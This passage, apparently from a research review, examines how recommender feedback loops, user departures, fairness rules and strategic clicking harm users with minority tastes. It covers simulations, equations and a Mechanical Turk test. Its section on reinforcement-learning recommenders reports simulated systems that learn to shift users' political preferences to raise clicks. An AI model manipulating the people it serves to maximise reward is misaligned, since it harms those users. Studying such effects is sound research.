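$$S_i=\frac{2}{3}\sum_{q=1}^{4}\left|\tau_{iq}-\frac14\right|.$$

Here $\tau_{iq}$ is resident $i$'s exposure to quartile $q$. The index is 0 for an even mix and 1 for someone who meets only one quartile. A mix of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% gives an index of about 0.27. The table gives the averages for Boston.

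| Resident's income quartile | Real visits | Recommender based on the resident's own past visits | Recommender based on similar people's visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.360 | 0.413 | 0.277 |
| Second | 0.292 | 0.346 | 0.225 |
| Third | 0.257 | 0.330 | 0.203 |
| Highest | 0.256 | 0.322 | 0.196 |

The recommender based on a resident's own visits was the most accurate in every area at predicting visits people had already made, which is the usual test. It was also the most segregating, because it kept sending people back to familiar places. The recommender based on similar people mixed the quartiles more but left more venues empty (in Boston, 62% compared with 46%).

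Weng and colleagues stress that the most accurate algorithm deepened the segregation of the poorest residents, who were already the most segregated. But their figures show that segregation rose more for the richest residents in all four areas. In Boston, for example, the index rose by 0.053 for the lowest quartile and 0.066 for the highest. The gap in segregation between the two groups therefore narrowed slightly, although everyone became more segregated.

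Of the three newer studies, only this one reports results for social groups, but its quartiles are equal in size, so none is a numerical minority. The index measures whom people meet, not how much they enjoy their meals. Someone with unusual taste in food could be poorly served in any quartile without changing the index.

The study's comparison of two corrections is still useful. One added a bonus to the score of every venue with few recent visitors. In Boston, it cut the share of empty venues by 54% to 75% while lowering accuracy by no more than 15%. The other matched each person's list to the share of less popular venues in their own past visits, and it cut the share of empty venues by at most 8.7%. Less popular venues were a small part of most people's histories, so lists matched to those histories contained few of them.

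### When the rule for users decides the result

Barlacchi and colleagues (2026) report that individual variety fell steadily over the two years at every adoption rate, and they attribute this to the feedback loop. But the rates they tested include zero, at which nobody takes a recommendation. If variety fell even then, the recommender can't be the whole cause.

The rule for independent choices may be enough to produce the decline. It draws 40% of a user's options from the most popular items and another 40% from the items the user already consumes most, then gives popular items extra weight. Simulated users therefore tend to repeat their past choices and choose popular items even without an algorithm. Comparing adoption rates is more informative because it shows what changes when recommendations replace some of those choices. But the baseline is this particular rule, and it would be different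 for people who explored more on their own.

Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025), in *From Monolith to Mosaic*, tested how well such rules match real people. Using 2,461 MovieLens users who had rated films throughout 2008, 2009 and 2010, they trained five recommenders on the first year and simulated the next two in 24 periods of 30 days. They ran the simulation with 14 choice rules, applying one rule to all users in each run. The rules included always taking the top two films, picking two at random, taking the two most popular, and five versions of the acceptance rule used by Mansoury and colleagues. They could then compare each simulated user's choices with the films the same person later rated.

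Simulated choices rarely matched real ones. Even the best combination matched at least one real choice in only 4.2% of periods, or about once in two years. That isn't surprising with nearly 14,000 films and about two ratings per user per period. The genre mix matched better, with averages from 0.83 to 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical. This is an easier test, though, because each final profile still contains the user's real ratings from before the simulation. A recommender that picked films at random scored up to 0.864, close to the best score of 0.873.

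The steepest version of the acceptance rule did best on genres, perhaps only because it adds so few films. If users accept each film independently with the stated probability, this rule adds about one film every three months. The rule that did worst adds about 3.4 films a month, while real users rated about 2.1. A simulated user who adds almost nothing keeps a profile made up almost entirely of real ratings. Ungruh and colleagues acknowledge that the number of films a rule picks affects how much a profile can change.

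Their main point is that the best rule differs from person to person. With a standard item-based recommender, the rule that was best on average was the best for only 25.8% of users, and it was the worst of all 14 for 5.7%. Taking the two most popular films was the worst rule for 22.8% of users but the best for 5.1%. A simulation that applies one rule to everybody will therefore misrepresent many people, and a good average won't show this.

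The paper compares individuals but doesn't test whether the misrepresented users were disproportionately women, light users or people with niche tastes. We therefore don't know whether a single rule suits the majority best. If it does, that would be a serious problem for research on minorities, because the simulation would be least reliable for the people it was meant to study. Simulated users played by language models would need the same person-by-person comparison.

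Giving each user the rule that had suited them best raised the average genre score only slightly, from 0.873 to 0.878 with one recommender and from 0.873 to 0.875 with another. Ungruh and colleagues chose each user's rule using the same two years of data on which they then tested it, so the gain on new data could be even smaller.

### Test users with no taste of their own

In *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users*, Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2020) did not try to make their users realistic. The simplest ones picked at random from whatever the system showed them and rated everything positively. Since these users had no preferences, any trend in what they consumed had to come from the recommender or from the items still available. The researchers could then add a preference and see how the system responded.

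They first gave test users the real viewing histories from MovieLens 1M, the dataset that Mansoury and colleagues used, and let each pick 150 more films from a matrix factorisation model's recommendations. The first recommendation was much more popular than the films in the user's history, but the popularity of later recommendations fell for almost every user. Test users who favoured popular films, in their choices or in their ratings, received more of them, and those who rated popular films badly received fewer.

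This is hard to reconcile with the argument in the study by Mansoury and colleagues that popularity must keep rising. If recommended films exceed the average popularity of the existing data by $\theta$, then adding $K$ of them to $|D|$ ratings raises that average by $K\theta/(|D|+K)$. They argue that the next recommendations will start from the higher average and so be more popular too. But this assumes that $\theta$ doesn't shrink. With one new film for each of 6,040 users, the average rises by just 0.6% of $\theta$ per round, so the next recommendations would be less popular if $\theta$ fell by slightly more than that.

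Two differences probably explain why one simulation found a rise and the other a fall. Yao and colleagues never recommended a film that the user had already seen, so over 150 steps their test users would have seen many of the hits, whereas the other simulation lasted only 20 rounds. They also updated each test user's profile but never retrained the model. Chaney's invented community and the food venues also showed much weaker effects when the system trained only once. Retraining seems to make the harm accumulate, at least in simulations.

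Yao and colleagues also tested a large neural recommender in commercial use, with millions of items. Each test user started with one random item. On average, the first recommendation took them from about the 50th percentile of popularity to the 83rd, and they were still there after 50 steps. The starting item made little difference. Users who began in the least popular quarter ended at the 82nd percentile, and those who began in the most popular quarter ended at the 84th.

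Test users who strongly avoided popular items ended up with items of middling popularity. The system therefore did adjust to an unusual taste, although its first recommendations suited a common one, as expected from the arithmetic for a new user. The test only covers a general taste for obscure items, so it can't show whether people with a particular rare interest would ever reach the items they wanted.

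### Random data can misrepresent a minority too

Showing people random items is one way to escape the feedback loop, because the recommender no longer determines what the data contain. A full random sample would cost too much, so platforms may run a small trial, measure how often people like the items, and use the result to correct the much larger record of ordinary use. *On the Fairness of Randomized Trials for Recommendation with Heterogeneous Demographics* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a work in progress, shows how this method can fail a group whose average response is different.

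The correction divides each recorded response by the probability that the system observed it, so that responses the system was unlikely to observe count for more. A common way to estimate that probability uses Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{seen}\mid\text{liked})=\frac{P(\text{liked}\mid\text{seen})\,P(\text{seen})}{P(\text{liked})}.$$

The ordinary record supplies the top line, and the random trial supplies $P(\text{liked})$, the share of the whole catalogue that people like.

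Suppose the majority, 80% of users, would like half the catalogue and the minority would like a tenth of it. The random trial would find that users like 42% of the catalogue on average. Suppose also that everyone has seen a tenth of the catalogue and liked 80% of what they saw. The formula then gives a probability of 0.19 that a user has seen an item they like, so each liked item they have seen counts as 5.25 items. For minority users, the true probability is 0.8 and the right weight is 1.25. After the correction, the system would estimate that they like 42% of the catalogue, when they really like 10%. A larger trial would measure the 42% average more precisely but wouldn't fix this error.

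In a toy system with five users and five items, Wang and colleagues found that learning from ordinary clicks produced 17% more clicks in total than random recommendations. The two worst-served users received 14% of those clicks, compared with 36% under random recommendations, so their clicks fell by about half. On real data, the correction slightly reduced inequality between users in a set of coat ratings (the Gini coefficient fell from 0.351 to 0.333) but slightly increased it in a set of song ratings (from 0.549 to 0.558). These coefficients compare individual users, so they don't show whether any particular group lost out.

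An A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one of two recommenders, has a simpler version of the problem. If a new system gives 80% of users a gain of 1 and the other 20% a loss of 2, the test will correctly show an average gain of 0.4. The loss appears only if someone analyses the minority separately, which requires knowing who belongs to it and having enough of its members in the test.

### Checks that make a simulation credible

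In a simulation with known tastes, the researcher can calculate what each user lost, which is a clear advantage over real data. In the model from *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024), the researcher can also identify users with unusual tastes. Every item has a quality and a position on a genre scale, every user has a preferred position, and utility is the item's quality minus its distance from that preferred position. A blockbuster of quality 1 at position 0 is worth 1 to a user who prefers position 0 but −1 to a niche user at position 2.

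In this model, recommendations based on past consumption pushed everybody towards blockbusters and brought users' average genres closer together, but barely changed each person's range of genres. A list of the most consumed items in every genre also brought users closer together but widened each person's range, a difference that a single measure of diversity would not have shown.

Known tastes are only one of the safeguards. The feedback-loop studies each have some of the others.

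| Study | True utility known? | Baseline | What the researchers varied about users | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaney and colleagues | Yes | Random and ideal rankings | How strongly rank affects choice | None |
| Mansoury and colleagues | No | None | Nothing | Men and women |
| Barlacchi and colleagues, 2025 | No | No recommendations | Adoption rate | Light, medium and heavy buyers |
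| Barlacchi and colleagues, 2026 | No | No recommendations | Adoption rate | None |
| Weng and colleagues | No | Real visits, random choice, no retraining | Adoption rate, in Boston | Income quartiles |

The study of men and women has the most direct evidence of harm to a smaller group, but it also has the fewest safeguards. The study that can measure utility doesn't define a minority. To show that retraining makes the minority's loss grow, a study would need both a known utility and results for a group of users who share a minority taste, and none of the five has both.

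Varying the adoption rate is also a limited check, because it changes how often users follow the recommender but not how they choose in either case. Weng and colleagues found that the ranking of their four algorithms by segregation held at every adoption rate they tried in Boston, which makes that ranking more trustworthy than the exact percentages. However, an algorithm's results in one setting are a poor guide to its results in another. LightGCN made Amazon customers more alike than any other algorithm did in the 2025 study, yet in Boston it left only 18% of venues empty, fewer than any of the four main algorithms.

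Field experiments are the hardest test for a simulation to pass, and so far their results conflict. Barlacchi and colleagues cite an experiment at an online retailer that found the same pattern as their 2025 simulation, with more variety for each customer and less across all customers. Weng and colleagues cite one on Spotify that found the reverse. In the Netflix experiment, recommendations became less concentrated even though the system was learning from behaviour it had helped to shape. Because that experiment counted titles, it can test a simulation's predictions about the whole audience but not about a minority.

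## When badly served users leave

The simulated users in those studies never leave, however poor their recommendations are, but real users can, and those the system serves badly have more reason to. When they leave, the system stops collecting their data, so its next version suits the rest of their group even less, and more of them leave. The damage is also hard to see, because an average over current users excludes the people who have left.

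### How a small lead grows

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe this spiral with two equations. Loss measures how badly the system serves a user, so a lower loss is better. Let $R_k$ be group $k$'s average loss and $\nu(R_k)$ the fraction of its members who stay for another round, which falls as the loss rises. If $b_k$ new members arrive in each round, the group's expected size $\lambda_k$ and its share of all users $\alpha_k$ are

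$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)}=\lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\bigl(R_k(\theta^{(t)})\bigr)+b_k,\qquad \alpha_k^{(t+1)}=\frac{\lambda_k^{(t+1)}}{\sum_j\lambda_j^{(t+1)}}.$$

Here $\theta^{(t)}$ is the model that minimises the average loss of the users present in round $t$. A larger group counts for more in that average, so the model fits it better. A larger fraction of its users then stay, and its share of all users grows.

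One of the paper's examples can be pictured as a radio station choosing one style on a scale from −1 to 1. One group of listeners wants −1 and the other wants 1. A listener's loss is the squared distance between the station's style and their own taste, and their probability of staying is $e^{-\text{loss}}$. The station minimises the average loss by playing the average of its listeners' tastes. When the groups are the same size, that average is 0, everyone has a loss of 1, and 37% of listeners stay each round. If 1,000 new listeners join each group per round, each group can hold steady at about 1,582 listeners.

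This balance is unstable. If one group reaches 51%, the station moves slightly towards its taste, so more of its members stay and more of the others leave. At first, that extra percentage point grows by about 10% per round. Eventually the station plays almost exactly what the larger group wants and keeps nearly all of that group's members. The smaller group's loss approaches 4, and fewer than 2% of its members stay for a second round. The smaller group settles at about 1,019 listeners, nearly all of whom have just arrived.

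A manager who looked only at current listeners would see a large improvement, because the average loss falls from 1 to 0.04 by the time the larger group makes up 99% of the audience. Over the same period, the loss of each minority listener rises from 1 to 3.92.

Hashimoto and colleagues prove a general condition for this kind of instability. Roughly, a fair balance breaks down if improving the model for one group makes it sufficiently worse for another, and if users react strongly enough to the difference. In the radio example, if loss is the plain distance instead of its square, the best single style jumps to the larger group's taste as soon as one group is larger, and no retention function can prevent this.

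### A minority created by chance

In a simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, two groups each start with 1,000 users and gain 1,000 more per round. The system separates points on a plane into two classes with a straight line. One line suits both groups fairly well, but the best line for either group alone does no better than chance for the other. Users leave in proportion to the errors they experience, so a group with 80% accuracy loses 20% of its members per round.

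The two groups began with equal numbers of users, and the system served both well, with similar accuracy. Random variation was enough to make one group slightly smaller, and retraining then fitted the system more closely to the larger one. In most runs, accuracy for the smaller group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds, and by round 500 its members had almost disappeared from the data.

Under this equation, a group never vanishes while newcomers keep arriving. With 1,000 arrivals per round and 50% accuracy, a group settles at 2,000 users. But a group with the same arrivals and 99% accuracy grows towards 100,000, which would leave the smaller group with about 2% of the total.

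Users with minority preferences may also stop joining if people prefer platforms where they find others like themselves. De Pasquale and colleagues give an example with 495 users in one group and 505 in the other. In each round, the platform recommends something to 40% of the first group and 50% of the second. Everyone else leaves, and a newcomer fills each empty place. The probability that a newcomer belongs to a group equals that group's share of users at the start of the round. A first-group share of $x$ therefore becomes $x(0.9+0.1x)$ on average after one round. It falls from 49.5% to about 26% after ten rounds and 4% after thirty, although the platform never changes how it treats either group.

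*Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) models this process as natural selection, where a group's fitness is the accuracy of the predictions it receives. Groups can go extinct in this model, but it leaves out outside forces that could prevent extinction, such as a steady supply of newcomers.

### Minimising the loss of the worst-served group

If a platform knew which group each user belonged to, it could train the model to reduce the loss of the worst-off group. Hashimoto and colleagues use distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) to provide the same protection without that knowledge. The designer chooses only a minimum size, $\alpha_{\min}$, for the groups to protect. The system then minimises the average loss under the least favourable of many possible reweightings of its users.

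If $P$ is the actual population and $Q$ a reweighted version of it, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q:\,D(Q\|P)\le r}\ \mathbb E_Q\bigl[\ell(\theta;Z)\bigr],\qquad r=\Bigl(\frac{1}{\alpha_{\min}}-1\Bigr)^2.$$

Here $\ell(\theta;Z)$ is the loss of user $Z$ under the model $\theta$, and $D$ is the chi-squared divergence, the average over $P$ of $(Q/P-1)^2$, which is zero if $Q$ leaves every weight unchanged. For a minority at least as large as $\alpha_{\min}$, one of the permitted reweightings puts all the weight on its members. The group's loss therefore cannot exceed the maximum, so lowering the maximum also lowers the limit on how badly the model can serve the group.

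The three items from the report's first example show the effect. Let each user's loss be 1 minus their utility, and set $\alpha_{\min}$ to 20%.

| Item | Loss of a majority user (80%) | Loss of a minority user (20%) | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.3 |

Ordinary training picks A, which has the lowest average loss. DRO picks C, the compromise, and all it needs is the list of losses.

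For larger models, Hashimoto and colleagues use an equivalent form that is easier to train. It subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each user's loss, ignores anyone below the threshold, and minimises the average square of what remains. With $\eta=0.2$, a minority user's loss from A contributes $0.7^2=0.49$, while their loss from C contributes 0.01. The system can try several values to find a suitable threshold.

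In the simulation with two groups, DRO stopped the spiral and kept accuracy at about 80%. Accuracy for a minority of just 1% was still 75%. But protecting the minority can make results worse for everyone else. Suppose the minority is 10% of listeners in the plain-distance version of the radio example. Ordinary training selects the style the majority wants, and the average loss is 0.2. DRO selects a style close to the midpoint, which halves the minority's loss but raises the average fivefold, because everyone now has a loss of about 1.

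Noise is a more serious practical problem. With $\alpha_{\min}$ at 20%, $r$ is 16, which allows reweightings that put all the weight on 6% of users. Suppose 74% of users are in the majority, 20% are in the minority, and 6% are bots that report a loss of 1 from A and C but none from B. The worst-case loss is then 1 for A and C and 0.8 for B, so DRO shows everyone B, the item the majority likes least. If the bots instead reported a loss of 1 from every item, all three items would have the same worst-case loss, and DRO would give no basis for choosing between them.

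Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker's accounts can look just like a badly served minority. Statisticians usually give outliers less weight, whereas DRO gives them more. When they wrote, it was an open question whether an algorithm could protect unknown groups and also resist outliers. The users with the highest losses also may not share a taste or anything else a platform could act on.

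Researchers have since applied robust methods to recommenders, but not always for this purpose. *Distributionally robust optimization for recommendation selection* (2026) chooses for each user the list with the highest total rating under the worst plausible assumptions about that user's ratings. This protects users from overconfident predictions, but the method handles each user separately, so it doesn't compare groups.

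### A test with people

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested DRO with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers retyped tweets on a virtual keyboard that suggested the next word. The tweets came from two estimated demographic groups, whose dialects the researchers call African-American English and Standard-American English.

The researchers trained ten suggestion systems on a collection of 366,361 tweets. Five used ordinary training and five used DRO, with African-American English making up 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% of the training data. Each worker retyped ten tweets in one dialect using one system, then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the suggestions in their own writing. Fifty workers tested each combination of system and dialect, giving 1,000 responses.

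Running the experiment over many rounds would have cost too much, so the researchers used the answers to estimate how satisfaction and retention depended on the mix of dialects. They then put those estimates into the equations. For the minority dialect, median satisfaction was 4.0 with DRO, compared with 3.7 with ordinary training, and retention was 85%, compared with 70%. Satisfaction and retention for the majority dialect fell only slightly.

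Raising a group's retention from 70% to 85% per round would eventually double its size, if the same number of newcomers joined each round. Members would stay for an average of 6.7 rounds instead of 3.3.

However, nobody in this experiment left a service. The researchers used a "yes" on a survey as a proxy for retention, and they assigned the dialects, so a worker who typed African-American English didn't necessarily speak it. The workers' comments also suggest that they valued help with slang more than help with common words, so the loss that the models minimised was not quite what users cared about.

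### Fairness rules and reasons for leaving

That mismatch is central to Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*. They use the same retention equation for a system that accepts or rejects people according to whether their score exceeds a threshold. The system knows everyone's group and minimises the average loss, subject to one of four fairness rules:

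- **Same threshold:** both groups face the same cut-off.
- **Equal opportunity:** unqualified people have the same chance of acceptance in both groups.
- **Statistical parity:** the system accepts the same proportion of each group.
- **Equal loss:** the system makes errors at the same rate for both groups.

If people leave because of errors, only the equal-loss rule keeps the groups in proportion to their numbers of newcomers. Under the other three, Zhang and colleagues prove that once a group's share begins to fall, it keeps falling towards a limit. (The proof assumes that the groups start in proportion to their arrivals and are growing.)

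Those three rules tie the thresholds together, so raising one group's threshold means raising the other's. The system then has to settle on a compromise between what suits each group, and that compromise favours the larger group. With no fairness rule, it could set each threshold separately, and neither group's size would affect how well the system served the other. A badly chosen rule can therefore start a spiral that wouldn't otherwise happen.

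The groups' sizes eventually reach the ratio

$$\frac{N_a}{N_b}=\frac{\beta_a}{\beta_b}\cdot\frac{1-\pi_b}{1-\pi_a},$$

where $\beta$ is the number of newcomers per round and $\pi$ the final retention rate. With equal arrivals, retention rates of 90% and 80% make one group twice as large as the other. Rates of 95% and 70% make it six times as large.

Decisions can also change who is in a group. For example, if the system makes more errors about a group's qualified members, they may leave first, leaving fewer of them in the next round of data. Zhang and colleagues prove that the gap between the groups can then widen faster than if each group's mix of qualified and unqualified members had stayed fixed, provided the mix changes slowly enough.

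Equal loss preserves a group's share of users but doesn't ensure that the group is served well. Suppose two groups each gain 1,000 users per round, and their losses are 0.1 and 0.2. If the fraction of users who leave each round equals their group's loss, the groups settle at 10,000 and 5,000. The system could equalize the losses by raising the first group's to 0.2. Both groups would then settle at 5,000, in proportion to their equal arrivals, but the second group would be no better off.

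The rule also works only if people leave because of errors. Loan applicants may care more about rejection than about accuracy, and listeners may leave because their recommendations are monotonous, even if they like each song. Zhang and colleagues propose starting from a model of why people leave and deriving the rule from it. Their tests used synthetic data and census records with simulated departures, so the tests show how the rules behave once the reason for leaving is known, but not how to find that reason.

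### Departures from a music service

*Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measures real departures, using about 410 million interactions on a large commercial music service. Some of the researchers work at Amazon Music. Users count as niche-heavy if at least 70% of their interactions are with niche items, and as popular-heavy if at least 70% are with popular ones. Users count as having left after 30 days in a row without activity. Close to half of the niche-heavy users left, compared with a quarter of the popular-heavy users.

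People who left also tended to click further down the recommendation list, which suggests that the system ranked what they wanted too low. But the comparison doesn't prove that poor recommendations made them leave. Someone who plays only a few songs can easily reach the 70% mark, and light users may be more likely to leave any service. The categories are also based on how popular people's songs are, so the niche-heavy group includes people with very different tastes.

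The paper's mathematical model reduces recommendation to guessing whether each visitor belongs to the mainstream or the niche group. A correct guess makes the visitor's group visit more often, and a wrong one makes it visit less often. If the mainstream group's share of users is above a certain threshold, the system misjudges most niche users, and under a further condition the niche group's visits fall to zero. The two groups can't both disappear, because a system that minimises its average error can't do worse than random guessing for both.

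Niche users can leave even when mainstream users aren't a majority. In one simulation, the two groups were equal in size, yet the niche group left. The niche group's average features pointed in roughly the same direction as the mainstream group's but were weaker, so the system wrongly treated niche users as mainstream. When the mainstream group's share was 25%, both groups stayed.

A platform that checks retention only early on can also wrongly conclude that both groups are doing well. In another run with equal groups, visits from both rose at first. As the mainstream group's visits rose faster, the threshold dropped from 0.53 to 0.49, just below that group's share of 0.5. Niche users' visits then began to fall, and those users eventually left.

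Shashidhar and colleagues fitted the model to the music data, and it predicted that all niche users would leave. Niche users did leave at a higher rate than other users, but about half of them stayed. Shashidhar and colleagues also report that equalising error rates between the groups reduced the problem in experiments, which is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' result for departures driven by errors.

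### Recommenders that plan ahead

The systems described so far minimise the current round's loss without accounting for which users will remain in the next. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximise its total reward over a sequence of rounds, so the system may accept fewer clicks now for more later. It could learn to keep users who would otherwise leave, but it could also learn to change what users want or to neglect those who are hard to please. Two early simulations of political news feeds show some of these behaviours.

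Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated five users, each of whom received 30 articles from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The "strong left" user had a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. The centrist had a 40% chance of clicking on a centrist article and a 20% chance for each of the others. They assumed, based on research into polarisation, that receiving an article from the opposing side makes left- and right-wing users more likely to click on their own side's articles afterwards, up to a 75% chance.

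The researchers trained a recommender with Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each possible action. For left- and right-wing users, the recommender learned to first identify which side the user was on, then show mostly articles from the opposing side, and finally, in the second half of the sequence, show articles the user agreed with.

Showing opposing articles can increase total clicks even though those articles get few. Suppose each one raises the user's chance of clicking on their own side's articles by a tenth of its current value. Seven of them would raise the strong left user's chance from 40% to the 75% limit, while losing about 2 clicks. The remaining 23 articles would then get about 8 more clicks than they would have at 40%.

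The policy pushed four of the five users further towards their own side and gave the centrist mostly centrist articles. The centrist's preferences stayed the same because the simulation gave the recommender no way to change them. Nothing suggests that the policy served one type of user badly in order to serve the others better. It also did about as well as a simple baseline that recommended at random for the first ten articles and then used only the most successful source. Users couldn't leave, so the simulation can't show whether the opposing articles would have driven them away.

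In the master's thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) simulated users who could leave. The users had political views between −1 and 1, and the articles came in seven categories from far left to far right. A user's satisfaction fell whenever they ignored a recommendation, and once it was low enough they might leave. Users' views also shifted towards articles close to their own position and away from distant ones. Sparr tested each recommender on the same 1,000 users, for up to 500 recommendations each.

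| Recommender | What it earned a reward for | Click rate | Users who left | Users it served worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | Not trained; found each user's favourite category | 61% | 20% | Far left, who mostly got left-wing articles |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Any click | 60% | 15% | Far left and far right |
| Polarising | Clicks on far-left and far-right articles | 59% | 18% | Centre |
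| Depolarising | Clicks on centre and near-centre articles | 51% | 23% | Far left and far right |

Ordinary reinforcement learning kept more users than the baseline. It almost never recommended far-left or far-right articles, and treated users with extreme views like more moderate users on the same side. The users with extreme views clicked less and were more likely to leave. Sparr's formula for generating users makes only about 5% of users far left and 2% far right.

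This is the closest either simulation comes to an ordinary recommender that neglects a minority while the average improves. But Sparr reports the baseline's departures only for all users together, so we can't tell whether more users with extreme views left than before. About 70 of the 1,000 test users would have had extreme views, and 150 users left, so users with extreme views can't account for most of the departures.

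By the end, no far-right users and relatively few far-left users remained. Some had left and others had moved towards the centre. On a real platform, a survey of the remaining users would record fewer extreme views in either case, so it couldn't show whether users had been persuaded or had left.

The polarising recommender is a clearer case of one type of user losing out. Nearly half of the centre users left, although the overall departure rate was below the baseline's 20%. Centre users made up about 15% of the population, so they would account for roughly 75 of the 180 departures, and only about 12% of other users left. This shows that a low overall departure rate can hide heavy losses in one group. However, Sparr designed this recommender to get no reward from moderate articles, so one rewarded for any click might not cause such losses.

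### Whether a longer view protects a minority

De Pasquale and colleagues argue that a platform planning over a long period can improve its overall performance by being fair, partly because fairer treatment keeps more users. Whether this works depends on how users react to small differences in quality. The earlier 80/20 population can illustrate this, with a platform that must show everyone the same item and tries to get as many visits as possible.

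| How users decide whether to return | Average visits with A | Average visits with C |
|---|---|---|
| Probability is 0.9 times utility | 8.2 | 3.4 |
| Probability is 0.9 if utility is at least 0.5, and 0.5 otherwise | 8.4 | 10 |

In the first row, users react to every small drop in quality. By moving from A to C, the platform loses far more majority visits than it gains from the minority, so planning further ahead only strengthens the case for A. In the second row, users stay as long as the item is good enough, so C keeps everyone and the platform has a commercial reason to compromise. We could therefore judge a minority's prospects better from real retention curves than from how far ahead the platform plans.

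Finding out what users want is also riskier when they might leave. In the model from Besbes and colleagues, testing a niche item on a majority user loses only about a tenth of a click, and with 100 visits per user the test is worthwhile if the minority exceeds about 0.6% of users. If the test also made 1% of majority users leave for good, each departure would lose more than 80 future clicks, raising the average loss per test to almost one click. Testing would then be worthwhile only if the minority made up at least about 6% of users.

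*Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025) analyses a general form of this problem. The platform knows how common each type of user is but not which type it is serving, and a poor recommendation can make the user leave. In a broad class of cases, the best policy stops exploring after a finite number of recommendations. A platform following this policy could settle on the wrong type for a user whose tastes it hasn't yet identified.

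Leaving harms minority users less if another service suits them better. But a platform that learns only from the people who choose it can become too specialised to serve anyone else, a problem that *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026) calls overspecialisation. The paper proposes that platforms query one another's models to learn about users they never see. Otherwise, a platform that has lost minority users would have little data to help it win them back.

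## Minority users who hide their mainstream tastes

Minority users who stay on a platform can also be misrepresented in its data. Many people know that what they watch now affects what they see later, so someone who wants a niche feed may skip a popular video she would have enjoyed, because the system might take her for a typical user. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) models this behaviour and shows that it can burden a minority even when the platform wants exactly what its users want.

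### One click too many

Their model has three phases:

1. The platform commits to a rule that turns a user's viewing history into a recommendation, and users know the rule.
2. In a learning phase, the platform shows each user a mix of content and records what they watch.
3. The platform applies the rule and recommends one kind of content from then on.

A user gets a payoff of 1 for watching a video they like, −1 for watching one they dislike, and 0 for skipping. The platform gets the same payoff as the user, but it assumes that users watch every video they like and no others. The exploration policies of Besbes and colleagues also rely on clicks that reflect users' real tastes.

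A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose that the learning phase consists of one mainstream and one niche video, and that the platform then fills a feed of 20 videos with one kind or the other. The groups like a typical video of each kind with these probabilities:

| | Majority user (80%) | Minority user (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream video | 90% | 50% |
| Niche video | 10% | 80% |

A niche feed is worth 0.3 more per video than a mainstream feed to a minority user, but 0.8 less to a majority user. The platform should therefore choose the niche feed only if the user is at least 73% (0.8/1.1) likely to belong to the minority. If everyone clicks honestly, Bayes' rule gives the following:

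| What the user watches | Probability of being in the minority | Feed |
|---|---|---|
| Niche video only | 91% | Niche |
| Both | 53% | Mainstream |
| Neither | 22% | Mainstream |
| Mainstream video only | 3% | Mainstream |

A minority user who clicks on even one mainstream video does not get the niche feed. An honest minority user gets that feed only 40% of the time, when she happens to like the niche video and dislike the mainstream one. Her expected total across both phases is 13.7.

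She can do better by always skipping the mainstream video and always watching the niche one, even if she dislikes it. This guarantees her the niche feed and raises her total to 16.6. If the platform knew her tastes, she would get 17.3. She loses 0.7 by hiding her mainstream tastes, because half the time she skips a mainstream video she would have liked, and a fifth of the time she watches a niche video she doesn't like.

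The platform gains nothing when users give up enjoyment to hide their mainstream tastes. They do so because what they watch affects later recommendations, and the video they would enjoy most now may lead to worse ones. Haupt and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions on users' tastes and the platform's recommendation rule, at least some users will have a reason to distort their choices if they care enough about the future.

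### Why the majority has less to hide

A majority user in the example risks getting the wrong feed only if she likes the niche video and dislikes the mainstream one, which happens 1% of the time. In that case she can skip the niche video, so she gives up 0.01 on average to protect her feed, compared with 0.7 for a minority user.

Most of this gap comes from the sizes of the groups. If the niche group were 80% of users and had the same tastes, its members would get the niche feed after watching both videos or neither. They would need to hide something only a tenth of the time, for an average loss of 0.1. When the platform can't tell which group a user belongs to, it treats them as part of the larger one, as it does with a new user who has no history.

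*Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) studies this default without strategic users. The platform receives a noisy signal of each user's type and recommends what is most likely to suit them. Suppose the two types have average signals of 0 and 1, the minority is 20% of users, and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. Then 62% of minority users and 95% of majority users get the right content. If the standard deviation doubles, the figures become 19% and 97%. More noise makes the platform rely more on group sizes, which slightly helps the majority.

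Haupt proves that when the noise is symmetric between the groups, the platform can't recommend minority content more often than the minority's share of users. This limit doesn't hold for every kind of noise. A system might correctly identify every minority user but misclassify a quarter of the majority as minority users. In an 80/20 population, it would then recommend minority content 40% of the time, and the bad recommendations would go to majority users.

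Hiding can also hurt other members of the group. Suppose the minority in the video example were 40% of users. If everyone clicked honestly, 75% of the people who watched both videos would be minority users, enough for the platform to give this audience a niche feed, so no one would need to avoid mainstream content. But if all minority users avoid it anyway, only majority users watch both videos. A platform that retrains on this data will give the mainstream feed to anyone who watches both, so a minority user who stops hiding will lose the niche feed. Haupt and colleagues prove more generally that, with two groups, a user is never worse off, and may be better off, if the rest of her group clicks honestly.

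The platform's data would also misrepresent minority users, showing that they never like mainstream videos and always like niche ones, when the true figures are 50% and 80%.

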